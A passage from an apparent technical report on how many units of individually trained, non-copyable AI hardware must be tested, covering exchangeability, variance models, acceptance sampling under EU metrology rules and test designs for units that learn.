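To generalise from tested units to untested ones, an evaluator has to assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change what the evaluator expects of them. Formally, if y₁ to yₙ are the scores of n units, the joint probability of those scores is the same for every reordering π of the units:

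$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = P(y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(n)})$$

Units are exchangeable if the evaluator has no reason, before testing, to expect one to do better or worse than another. They can still differ a great deal. Exchangeability lets the evaluator use results from tested units to draw conclusions about the others, and those conclusions are more precise when the units vary less.

A hand-picked unit can't be assumed to represent the others. If a developer makes ten units, tests them all and submits the best, its score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the design's mean, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because engineers naturally prefer to demonstrate a unit that works well. The Edinburgh engineers avoided the problem by picking five of their ten chips at random, so results from those five support claims about the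 other five.

Results from tested units do not automatically support claims about a later production run. A factory may change a supplier or recalibrate a machine, and a developer may revise the training software. Living cultures can differ between batches even without a deliberate change, as Wagenaar and colleagues found with rat neurons. An evaluator can allow for this by treating units as exchangeable only within a batch. Testing five units from the same batch then provides only one observation at the batch level.

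Units that learn in use also stop being exchangeable because each acquires its own history, as Jaeger expected of individually trained hardware. Suppose one unit spends a year answering a bank's customers and another spends it directing warehouse robots. Testing a new unit would give an evaluator little information about how either of them now behaves. To make claims about units in service, the evaluator has to sample units in service.

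Training records can help an evaluator decide which units to group together. In the PolyPythias experiment, van der Wal and colleagues found two runs with outlying accuracy. Both were of the largest model, and they were the only runs in which the training error had suddenly spiked. The spikes would have given an evaluator a reason to test these two runs separately, but only if the evaluator had access to the training logs as well as the finished models.

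### A model with two levels

Statisticians describe this situation with a model that has one level for units and another for repeated runs:

$$y_{ir} = \mu + u_i + e_{ir}$$

Here y is the score of unit i on run r. The design mean μ is the average over all the units that the same process would produce. The unit effect u is the difference between one unit's long-run average and the design mean, and e is run-to-run noise. If the unit effects have variance σᵤ² and the noise has variance σₑ², the share of the variance that lies between units is

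$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When ρ is close to 0, most of the differences are noise, and ten runs on one unit are nearly as informative as one run on each of ten units. Repeating a test on the same unit adds very little information when ρ is close to 1.

When repeated runs on a unit are almost identical, even trivial differences between units will push ρ towards 1, so a high ρ does not mean that units differ greatly. To judge how far one unit's result applies to the others, an evaluator needs the between-unit standard deviation σᵤ, in points of score.

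AI evaluators have begun to use similar statistical models to study test questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, recommends a method that separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. In its example, a group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks, but the averages alone did not show that the results varied in different ways. On a task about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, their results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

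### Applying the model to the Edinburgh chips

The measurements in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* are detailed enough for a rough calculation. The five chips' average scores fell between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points below the software's, a range of 1.34 points. For five values drawn from a bell curve, the range is on average 2.326 standard deviations, which gives

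$$\sigma_u \approx \frac{1.34}{2.326} \approx 0.576$$

The standard deviation between runs on one chip was below 0.14 points. Taking 0.14 as the noise, the share of variance between chips is

$$\rho \approx \frac{0.576^2}{0.576^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 0.94$$

About 94 per cent of the variance thus lies between chips. An evaluator can also predict the average score of a sixth chip. The 95 per cent prediction interval extends on either side of the five chips' mean by

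$$2.776 \times 0.576 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.75 \text{ points}$$

The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t distribution and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five chips give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 1/5 under the square root allows for error in the estimated mean. If the mean is near the middle of the range, at about 97.1 per cent, the sixth chip should score between about 95.4 and 98.9 per cent. An interval that had to contain all five untested chips, rather than just one, would be wider.

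With only five chips, a standard calculation puts the true between-chip standard deviation between about 0.35 and 1.7 points, and ρ between roughly 86 and 99 per cent. Most of the variance therefore lies between chips under any plausible estimate, but how much untested chips might differ remains quite uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that chip averages follow a bell curve. The engineers tested for normality only among the ten runs on each chip, not across chips. There is some reason to doubt the assumption. The top of the prediction interval is slightly above the software's score of 98.65 per cent, although none of the five chips came within 0.8 points of that score. In the test without recharging, the same chips also seemed to form two groups rather than one bell curve. An estimate of between-unit variation applies only to the quantity measured, so an evaluator would need a separate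 one for endurance.

Part of the difference between chips could also come from the choice of test images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), image classifiers trained from different seeds averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy, and a few scored above 95. After long training, the classifiers that did best on one part of the test images did hardly any better than average on the other part, so their advantage was mostly luck with particular images.

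For a chip that scores about 97 per cent on 4,078 images, luck in which images were tested produces a standard deviation of about 0.26 percentage points. This could explain roughly a fifth of the variance between the Edinburgh chips, and less if they tend to fail on the same images. NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator of device-bound models would often want to generalise to both untested questions and untested units.

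### Why repeated tests on one unit are not enough

Ten runs on one Edinburgh chip were a poor guide to the other four, and the model shows why more runs would not have helped. Each score from a single unit contains the same unit effect u₁, so u₁ disappears when the evaluator subtracts the unit's average from its individual scores:

$$y_{1r} - \bar{y}_1 = (\mu + u_1 + e_{1r}) - (\mu + u_1 + \bar{e}_1) = e_{1r} - \bar{e}_1$$

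Repeated scores from one unit vary only because of noise, so a typical unit and a far from typical one can produce the same pattern of scores. With one unit, the evaluator can estimate the sum of the design's mean score μ and the unit's deviation from it, u₁, as precisely as time allows, but cannot separate the two or estimate σᵤ, the standard deviation between units. A second unit gives a first, very poor estimate of σᵤ. The number of units an evaluator needs depends on the claim, and the next section gives the formulas.

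Other evidence can partly make up for having only one unit. An evaluator might use the variation measured in an earlier version of the design, or simulate the effect of known manufacturing tolerances. The margin of error would then depend on the assumption that units of the new design vary by a similar amount, which the evaluator cannot check from one unit's scores.

Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a multi-level statistical model to nearly 30,000 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. Some models work better with particular scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold can change their ranking. Adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, but it cannot show how a model would have done with a scaffold that nobody tried.

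### Average performance, presence and absence

Three kinds of claim about a design need different evidence. The two-level model handles claims about average capability, such as "units of this design answer 90 per cent of these questions correctly". One unit gives an unbiased estimate if the evaluator picked it at random, but the evaluator cannot give a valid margin of error. The error can be large enough to affect decisions. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the failure rate of a single model typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its training data. When they compared two sets of data using one model trained on each, they ranked the sets wrongly 23.4 per cent of the time. An evaluator comparing two hardware designs with one unit of each could make the same mistake.

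Showing that a design can produce a capability is easier, because one unit can be enough. If one unit reliably helps a user plan a cyberattack, then the design can produce a unit that does so. This inference doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if the unit was chosen because it was the most capable. The evaluator only needs to repeat the test on that unit, to rule out a lucky run, and confirm that the unit was made in the ordinary way. The result doesn't show how many other units have the capability, but a regulator may not need to know that before asking for safeguards.

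The third kind of claim is that a dangerous behaviour is absent from every unit. Testing one unit cannot establish this, however thorough the tests are. If one unit in ten had the behaviour, a randomly chosen unit would lack it nine times out of ten. Even if the evaluator tested every unit but one, the last could still have the behaviour. Failing to find the behaviour in a unit also doesn't prove that the unit lacks it.

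A capability can be present in one version of a model and absent from another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced some of its final layers with random values, and trained it further on news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the training material, the models formed two groups. One group scored close to zero because those models never learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25 per cent, about the level of guessing, and some of its models did better.

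An evaluator who received a model from the higher group could correctly conclude that this training can produce a model that handles the format, but one who received a model from the lower group might wrongly conclude that it cannot. The average of all 80 scores would describe neither group well, and a bell curve fitted to them would be misleading.

The same experiment suggests that a strongly trained capability may vary less. When exam questions made up more than 20 per cent of the material, all 80 models learned the format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned it under every seed when they made up only 10 per cent. Results from one unit may therefore be a better guide to heavily trained skills than to skills at the edge of what the design can learn. The latter could include dangerous capabilities that have only just begun to appear.

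One unit can also have weaknesses that another lacks. Chang and colleagues studied prompts that made a model fail at least nine times in ten. These prompts were as reliable against a model from another pretraining run on the same data only 60.9 per cent of the time. Some of the shortfall is noise, because the figure was only 75 per cent even for models from the same run. Still, a prompt that one unit refuses could work on another.

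A claim about every unit must be based on something that all the units share. A chip with 16 neurons cannot write a computer virus, so evaluators don't need to test each chip for that ability. A unit with no network connection cannot send data over a network, whatever it has learned. Mathematical proofs about small analog circuits could also support a claim about every unit. Such arguments are harder to make for a large model, because its dangerous behaviours depend on what it has learned rather than on a simple physical limit.

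### Is there a trade-off between uniqueness and general results?

There is an argument that device-bound models cannot be both truly unique and easy to evaluate as a group. Test results carry over only if units are alike. But if units are that alike, a developer should be able to copy the learned parameters from one to another, and the model would not really be bound to its device. If the parameters work on only one device, that device's particular flaws must matter, so test results should not carry over either. On this view, the more results carry over between units, the less the models qualify as mortal computation.

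Some engineering evidence suggests that test results from one device apply better to others when the model's parameters are trained for robustness. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, parameters fitted to one optical device lost a third of their accuracy on others, while parameters trained for robustness lost almost none. The steepest curvature of the training error, which measures how sharply the error rises when the parameters change slightly, was 246 for the device-fitted parameters and 0.39 for the robust ones. Low curvature makes devices that use the same parameters behave more alike, but it also makes the parameters easier to copy. A developer who trains this way therefore makes test results more general by making the model less tied to one device.

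The argument does not hold in general, because units can behave alike without having interchangeable parameters. Each unit's parameters can compensate for that unit's flaws, so different parameters on different hardware can produce the same result. In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, parameters fitted to one highly flawed photonic chip worked almost perfectly on that chip but much less well on others. If a developer fitted every chip separately, the chips would give almost identical answers even though none could use another's parameters.

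However, those chips were all meant to reproduce the same circuit, which exists as a digital description. Their function could be copied even though each chip's individual settings could not. A design with such a reference is already less unique, since anyone with the description could fit a new chip to it. The trade-off may therefore be more about a unit's function than its parameters.

Units that learn directly from data have no common reference, and they agree less. Van der Wal and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to models trained from different seeds and compared their answers. At the end of training, the models' average accuracy was much the same, but their agreement on Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. For such units, an evaluator may be able to generalise about average scores but not about particular answers.

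Hinton's proposal to train a new device on an old one's outputs would fall in between. Evaluators would compare the new device with a physical device they had already tested, and the two would be only as similar as the training allowed. Before relying on the earlier results, an evaluator could measure the similarity by giving both devices the same inputs, including difficult ones.

Two trained pilots can land an aircraft in much the same way, even though nobody could transfer the connections in one pilot's brain to the other's. Licensing bodies still examine each pilot, but they can use the same exam because they expect the training to produce broadly similar skills.

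Neuroscientists have measured this kind of similarity in crabs. A small circuit of nerve cells makes a crab's stomach muscles move in a regular rhythm. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports that the circuit's properties, such as how easily particular currents flow through a cell, vary two- to sixfold from one animal to another. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. The animals cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature. The first paper notes that wild crabs face such changes, so the animals share the ability to cope.

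The similarity ends under extreme conditions. According to Marder, disturbances strong enough to make the rhythm "crash" reveal the underlying differences between animals. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes circuits that behave almost identically in normal conditions but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. Crab circuits are a distant analogy for AI hardware, but AI units could diverge in a similar way, because training makes them alike only in the conditions it covers. Even when several units perform similarly on ordinary tasks, evaluators should therefore run stress tests and attempt misuse on more than one of them.

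## How many units would have to be tested?

If an evaluator tests 59 randomly chosen units and all of them pass, there is good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the design's units are bad. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 units, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 2,995. Claiming that no unit is bad requires testing almost every one. These numbers assume that the units are exchangeable. They also assume that the test never misses a bad unit, which is hard to defend for AI.

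### The zero-failure rule

Call a unit bad if it has the fault the evaluator is looking for, and sound if it does not. If a share R of all units is sound, a randomly chosen unit passes with probability R, and n units all pass with probability Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that at least a share R is sound, the evaluator needs enough tests to make that probability no more than 1 − C:

$$R^n \le 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

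For 95 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of units are sound, this gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Quality engineers call the rule the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) uses it to derive the figure of 59. At 95 per cent confidence, dividing 3 by the share of bad units the evaluator wants to rule out gives the approximate number of units to test.

Process Excellence Network, a trade website, warns against assuming that 100 tests are enough to find a fault that affects one unit in 100. Even if 1 per cent of the design's units were bad, all 100 tested units would pass about 37 per cent of the time.

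A confidence of 95 per cent means that a design with too many bad units would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. A developer who kept submitting the same bad design for new tests would eventually get it through, so the evaluator has to count failed attempts too.

The rule also rejects many good designs. If only one unit in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 299 will contain at least one bad unit about 26 per cent of the time. The evaluator could allow one failure and test 473 units instead. This protects equally well against a design with 1 per cent bad units, and a design with one bad unit in 1,000 passes 92 per cent of the time. Allowing a failure makes sense when the unit is slightly inaccurate, but less so when it helps a user build a weapon, because a single such unit shows what the design can produce.

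### Batches and fleets

Each test in a small batch also reduces the number of units left to worry about. Suppose a batch of N units contains M bad ones. The probability that a random sample of n units includes none of them is

$$P(\text{miss all}) = \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If five units in a batch of 100 are bad, an evaluator who tests 44 has a 5.1 per cent chance of missing all five. Testing 45 lowers that chance to 4.6 per cent, so the evaluator needs 45 tests to rule out five or more bad units with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out two or more takes 78 tests. In an unlimited supply, ruling out a rate of 5 per cent or more takes 59.

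To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad unit in a batch of 100, the evaluator has to test 95 of them. The bad unit is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch, so the chance of missing it equals the share of units left untested, whatever the size of the batch.

At a limit of one bad unit in 1,000, a fleet of 10,000 units would contain ten bad ones on average. If the evaluator can draw the sample from the finished fleet, ruling out ten or more bad units takes about 2,590 tests, and ruling out even one takes 9,500. A regulator should therefore set the limit as a number of bad units in the whole fleet as well as a percentage, because a percentage that is tolerable for 50 units may not be for 50,000.

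### When a test misses bad units

Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it catches a bad unit. If a share p of units is bad, a randomly chosen unit now fails the test with probability ps, and the rule becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-ps)}$$

If a test catches a bad unit only half the time, the number of units that must be tested for a 1 per cent limit rises from 299 to 598. If it catches one in ten, the number rises to 2,995. Even testing every unit is no longer conclusive, because a lone bad unit has an even chance of passing a test with a sensitivity of one half.

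The evaluator has to estimate the test's sensitivity separately, because a set of passes could mean either that the units are sound or that the test is weak. One way would be to deliberately train a few units to have the fault and count how many the test catches. The estimate could be too high if deliberate faults are easier to find than natural ones.

False alarms can also make a sound design look faulty. If a test wrongly fails 1 per cent of sound units, a flawless design would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests. An automated judge of a model's answers can easily make mistakes at that rate, so an evaluator would need to investigate each failure before counting it.

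### How inspectors approve millions of meters

Legal metrology, the regulation of measurements used in trade and public protection, has long dealt with this problem. Inspectors check millions of instruments each year before they go on sale. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Measuring Instruments Directive, covers utility meters, taximeters and many other devices. Under two of the approval procedures in its Annex II, modules F and F1, the manufacturer chooses whether an independent body tests every instrument or a random sample from each batch. The manufacturer must make each batch homogeneous. If the sample passes, the whole batch is approved, except for any sampled instruments that failed.

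The Directive requires the sampling plan to link a 95 per cent chance of acceptance to batches in which less than 1 per cent of instruments fail to conform, and a 5 per cent chance to batches in which less than 7 per cent fail to conform. The aim is to accept good batches and reject bad ones, but the wording allows different plans.

In *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1 of the European Measuring Instruments Directive* (2021), Klauenberg, Müller and Elster disputed the official advice on how to read the first point. That advice came from WELMEC, an association of European legal metrology authorities, whose *Measuring Instruments Directive (2014/32/EU) Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018) required a plan's acceptance rate to fall to 95 per cent before the share of bad instruments reaches 1 per cent. A batch with exactly 1 per cent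 bad instruments would then fail at least 5 per cent of the time. Klauenberg and colleagues argued that such a batch should fail at most 5 per cent of the time. Both sides agreed that a batch with 7 per cent bad instruments should pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

The choice makes a large difference to manufacturers. Under the 2018 reading, the smallest plan tests 42 instruments and allows no failures. It rejects 34 per cent of large batches with 1 per cent bad instruments. Under the other reading, the smallest plan tests 109 instruments and allows three failures. It rejects 2.4 per cent of such batches and accepts 4.85 per cent of large batches with 7 per cent bad instruments.

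The 2018 reading also led to odd results for small batches. Suppose an inspector tests all 100 instruments in a batch under a plan that allows one failure. The inspector would know the batch's exact quality, but Klauenberg and colleagues point out that the 2018 reading still forbids the plan, because a batch with exactly one bad instrument would be certain to pass.

WELMEC suggested a 50-test plan for manufacturers with effective production control, but acknowledged that it carried a high risk, about 40 per cent, of rejecting acceptable batches. If only one instrument in 1,000 is bad, the 42-test plan passes about 96 per cent of batches and saves 67 tests on each. A developer of expensive AI units with very few faults might therefore prefer a smaller plan.

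WELMEC has since changed its position. Klauenberg and colleagues were discussing a revision with its working group in 2021, and *Resolutions of Session B of the 5th WELMEC e.V Committee Meeting* (Klenovsky, 2024) records the committee's approval of a revised guide in May 2024. According to *Guides*, WELMEC's online list of publications, the 2024 edition takes recent research into account. The Czech version, WELMEC's *Směrnice o měřidlech (2014/32/EU) Příručka k plánům výběru vzorků pro statistické ověřování* (2023), adopts the reading that Klauenberg and colleagues proposed and reproduces their simplified table of plans, so the English edition very probably does too. The guide is advisory and does not change the law.

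Some rows of that table show how slowly the sample grows with the batch:

| Instruments in the batch | Instruments to test | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | all | 0 |
| 19–25 | all but 4 | 0 |
| 55–99 | 34 | 0 |
| 100–199 | 58 | 1 |
| 450–1,499 | 86 | 2 |
| 1,500 or more | 109 | 3 |

If regulators applied these plans to living-neuron computers, they would test 16 of the 20 units in the Singapore rack, 58 of the 120 planned for Melbourne, and 86 if the Singapore site grew to 1,000. Testing that many would be affordable, but it would give weak protection by the standards of AI safety. A batch of 10,000 with 300 bad units would pass the 109-test plan about 59 per cent of the time. That pass rate may be acceptable when the bad units are water meters that slightly overcharge, but it is hardly acceptable when they are computers that help users plan cyberattacks.

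Klauenberg and colleagues question whether one pair of limits should cover every instrument. They contrast power meters in nuclear power plants with drinking cups in fast-food restaurants, and suggest that future rules set stricter limits where errors could do more damage. The practice of stating both risks in advance is a useful precedent for device-bound AI, but the percentages would have to be much lower.

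### Using results from earlier batches

An evaluator who has already tested several batches may not need to start again with each new one. *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, a draft technical report from the international standards body ISO, describes how to combine earlier results with new ones and give older data less weight. For example, if an evaluator counted 200 earlier passes at half weight, those passes would replace 100 new tests, and the number of new tests required for a 1 per cent limit would fall from 299 to 199.

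The saving is valid only if units in the new batch are exchangeable with those in the old batches. The ISO draft also leaves inspection error for later work, so evaluators would need to adjust its methods for a test that misses bad units.

### More units or more runs?

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more units and testing each unit more often. In the two-level model of the previous section, scores vary between units with variance σᵤ² and between runs on one unit with variance σₑ². If the evaluator runs m tests on each of n units, the variance of the estimated design mean is

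$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Testing more units reduces both terms, whereas running each unit more times reduces only the second. The Edinburgh engineers ran their test set ten times on each of five chips, for 50 runs in all. Using the variances estimated earlier, the standard error of the design mean is about 0.26 percentage points. It would have been 0.58 points with 50 runs on a single chip, and 0.08 with one run on each of 50 chips.

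Extra units cost money, however. Let a be the cost of obtaining and setting up a unit, and b the cost of one run. For a given budget, the variance is smallest when the number of runs per unit is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2}}$$

If setting up a unit costs as much as 100 runs, the Edinburgh figures give 2.4 runs per chip. If noise between runs were as large as the variation between units, the figure would be ten runs per chip. Either way, an evaluator should repeat the test on at least some units, because one run per unit cannot separate noise from real differences between units.

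For rare faults, repeated runs improve the sensitivity of the test. A test that catches a bad unit half the time on one run will catch it 75 per cent of the time in two, provided the runs are independent. For a 1 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence, the options are:

| Runs per unit | Chance of catching a bad unit | Units needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 598 | 598 |
| 2 | 75% | 398 | 796 |
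| 5 | 97% | 308 | 1,540 |

Testing more units with fewer runs each always reduces the total number of runs, but it may not be practical. Suppose a bad unit misbehaves in one run out of 100. With one run per unit, the evaluator would need nearly 30,000 units. With 299 runs per unit, 314 units would be enough, but the total would rise to about 94,000 runs. Few developers of individually trained hardware could supply 30,000 units, so longer tests on fewer units are the realistic choice.

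Independence is a strong assumption here. Repeating a test 299 times will not reveal a fault that appears only in response to a phrase the test doesn't contain. It would be better to use different prompts in the extra runs.

### Using scores instead of passes and failures

Recording only a pass or fail discards how close each unit came to the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, the evaluator can estimate the curve's mean and spread and calculate how many units should fall below a limit. For the five Edinburgh chips, the standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of chips score above roughly 94.7 per cent. Pass-or-fail testing would need 59 chips to support the same claim.

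The saving depends on results following a bell curve, and it is uncertain whether they do for these chips. The method also does not account for occasional outliers like those in the PolyPythias experiment. It is therefore better suited to testing accuracy and endurance than dangerous behaviour, where one unusual unit could matter more than the average.

### When to test every unit

Sampling saves little testing in a small fleet. The WELMEC plans require full inspection of any batch below 15 units and exempt only four units in a batch of 20. An organisation that runs a dozen device-bound models should expect to have them all tested.

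High stakes lead to the same conclusion in larger fleets. Testing one more unit costs some amount c. If a share p of units is bad, the test catches a bad unit with probability s, and a bad unit in service would cause harm L, then the test prevents an expected harm of psL. Testing every unit is worthwhile when

$$psL > c$$

If one unit in 1,000 is bad and the test is perfect, the evaluator should test every unit whenever a bad one would cause more than 1,000 times as much harm as a test costs. The ISO draft includes a similar method, which also counts costs such as recalls and damage to reputation. For AI, the share of bad units and the harm from each would both be guesses, but an evaluator could still use the comparison to see which guesses would justify testing only a sample.

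The case for testing every unit is also strong when units vary a lot. If a chip must score at least 95 per cent, then with a mean of 97.1 per cent and the estimated standard deviation of 0.576 points, only about one Edinburgh chip in 7,500 would fall short. But the results from the five chips are also consistent with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, in which case about 11 per cent would fall short. An evaluator could narrow that range by testing more chips, but if the spread turned out to be large, a bigger sample would not show which of the untested chips were weak.

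WELMEC notes, however, that testing every item is often impractical or too expensive, and sometimes impossible because the test destroys the item. A unit that learns from its test poses a similar problem. If the stakes call for testing every unit and the evaluator cannot do so safely, the remaining options are to restrict what the units may do or not deploy them.

### Failures nobody has listed

Meter inspectors check an instrument against a list of requirements, and it conforms only if it meets all of them. The Directive refers inspectors to tests in published standards, and where no standard exists, the independent body decides which tests are appropriate. There is no complete list of requirements for a general-purpose AI model, because users can ask it almost anything and some of its worst behaviours may be ones nobody has thought to test for. Critics could fairly object that acceptance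 sampling, which counts known defects, has little to offer here.

The formula supports part of the objection. If no test can trigger a particular fault, the sensitivity s for that fault is zero, and no number of units is enough to detect it. When 299 units pass every test, the evaluator can conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of units would fail any of the tests. This conclusion covers all the tests together, so adding tests does not require more units, but it does not cover anything the tests do not check.

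Evaluators can combine open-ended searching with sampling. They could first attack a few units intensively, using different people and methods, and turn each failure into a repeatable test. They could then run those tests on a large random sample to estimate how many units share the fault. The search would need several units because the type of attack that works best often differs between models from separate training runs, as Chang and colleagues found.

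Another approach is to sample situations instead of faults. The ISO draft applies acceptance sampling to AI classifiers by treating each classification as an item to inspect, and any mistake counts, whether or not anyone predicted it. An evaluator could likewise draw 2,995 conversations at random from a unit's ordinary use. If none contained a harmful answer, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the unit gives harmful answers in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Nobody would have to list the failures in advance, but reviewers would have to recognise them.

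That result would hold only for ordinary use of that unit. People who want to misuse a model look for the rare prompts that work, and a random sample of conversations may contain none of those prompts. For deliberate misuse, the number of units tested probably matters less than the skill and time that evaluators put into attacking each one.

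## How do you test a device that cannot be copied or reset?

An evaluator with only one unit has to run tests one after another, so a thorough evaluation could take months. If the unit learns during use, each test may also affect later results. Some of the most revealing tests of digital models involve retraining a spare copy, but the same tests would alter the only specimen of a device-bound model. Careful test design reduces these problems, but several remedies need extra units or a way to switch learning off.

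### One attempt at a time

METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, uses a suite of 228 tasks. Suppose an evaluator gives one device eight attempts at each task, and each attempt takes two hours on average. The total is

$$228 \times 8 \times 2 = 3{,}648 \text{ hours}$$

or 152 days of continuous running. With 100 copies of a digital model, the same work would take about a day and a half. The two-hour average is only an illustration, since METR's suite mixes short tasks with 31 that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Eight attempts is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model around eight times on each task. It now launches six runs per task, which would still occupy one device for 114 days.

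METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to restart some runs when the software breaks or a task needs fixing. On a single device, every restart lengthens the queue. If the device learns, the abandoned attempt may also have taught it part of the task.

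Even a unit that never learns in use can change over 152 days. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of memristors, which are resistors that hold a learned conductance, to tell four species of bear apart. One network lost no significant accuracy in the first week but was three percentage points worse after a month. Another, trained with an algorithm related to Hinton's Forward-Forward, held steady for two months. On hardware like the first network's, the model would be slightly worse by the last tasks of a long evaluation than it was for the first. The cells in a living-neuron computer survive for roughly six months, and 152 days is most of that time.

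The evaluator can save time by repeating only the tasks that need it. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator could give a device two attempts at every task and six more only where the first two results differed. If they differed on a third of the tasks, the total would fall to 1,824 hours, or 76 days. On some tasks that the device completes unreliably, the first two results would match by chance, and the evaluator would know less about those tasks.

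A device that could hold several conversations at once, as digital servers do, would also finish testing sooner. But if it learned during the conversations, they could influence one another.

### When the test changes the unit

The best measurements of this problem come from software agents that write notes to themselves. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that save lessons after each task and consult them later. The underlying language model stays fixed, so only the notes change. On one benchmark, with the tasks in their usual order, the better of two note-taking methods raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a gain that could be chance. With the tasks shuffled, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which may have given the agent sound lessons before it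 reached the harder tasks.

Note-taking also made repeated runs less alike, even when the tasks came in the same order. Variation between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. In one example, a map website failed to load properly, so the agent estimated a distance with a geometric formula. The estimate was sometimes right, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula afterwards.

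Some systems are less sensitive than others to the order of tasks. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found that simpler agents' results varied substantially between easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy sequences, while one method that kept revising its memory did well in both. An evaluator would therefore have to measure order effects for each design.

To test software on the same learning sequence in a different order, an evaluator can delete its notes and start again. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) points out that each new order requires rerunning the whole sequence, and most of its experiments use a single order because of the cost. A device that cannot be reset cannot start again, so testing a second order requires a second unit. If the results differ, the cause could be the order or a difference between the units. The evaluator can separate these effects only by randomly assigning several orders across many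 units.

### Separating ability from practice

Randomising the task order stops practice from favouring particular tasks, but it does not remove the effect of practice on the overall score. Suppose a unit starts with an expected score of a and gains g points with each task it completes. Over T tasks in random order, its expected average is

$$E[\bar{y}] = a + g\,\frac{T-1}{2}$$

With 228 tasks and a gain of only 0.05 points per task, the average is 5.7 points higher than the starting score. This average reflects the unit's performance halfway through the evaluation, not at its start or end.

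Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and often use parallel forms, which are tests with different questions of equal difficulty, so that people can't rely on remembered answers. However, *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* explains that scores also rise when people take an alternate form, so some of the improvement comes from general familiarity. It cites an analysis of many studies in which scores rose until about the third sitting and then seemed to level off. Practice sessions could bring a device to a similar plateau before the real test, but the evaluator would then be testing a practised unit. Test designers also check that parallel forms are equally hard by trying them on large groups of people, and there may be too few device-bound units for that.

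Anchor tasks are a small set of tasks that the evaluator repeats at intervals. If the anchor score rises by three points during the evaluation, the evaluator can subtract a matching amount from later results. This correction may be too large, because the device practises the anchors more than anything else. The measured change also depends on which tasks serve as anchors. Renaudineau and colleagues found that most of the images a network began to misclassify in the weeks after training lay near the borders between species, so borderline tasks would reveal a change early but exaggerate its average size.

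An evaluator could estimate the size of the practice effect by repeatedly testing spare units as a control group. Bartels, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2010), in *Practice effects in healthy adults*, tested 36 healthy people seven times in a year so that researchers could interpret repeated tests of patients. But *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* notes that people may differ in how much they gain from practice. If devices also differ, a correction based on the average gain will be wrong for some of them.

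Rest periods are useful mainly because analog components take time to settle. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, tested an IBM array of 32 memristors and found that conductances kept shifting for up to a week after they were set. Earlier work on similar devices found the largest shift within the first second. An evaluator who tested a unit immediately after it learned would partly measure this temporary state.

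Evaluators cannot rely on rest to undo learning. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* reports that longer gaps between tests reduce people's gains from retesting, but *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* cites evidence that these gains may last up to seven years. Rest also lengthens an evaluation that may already take months.

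### Switching learning off

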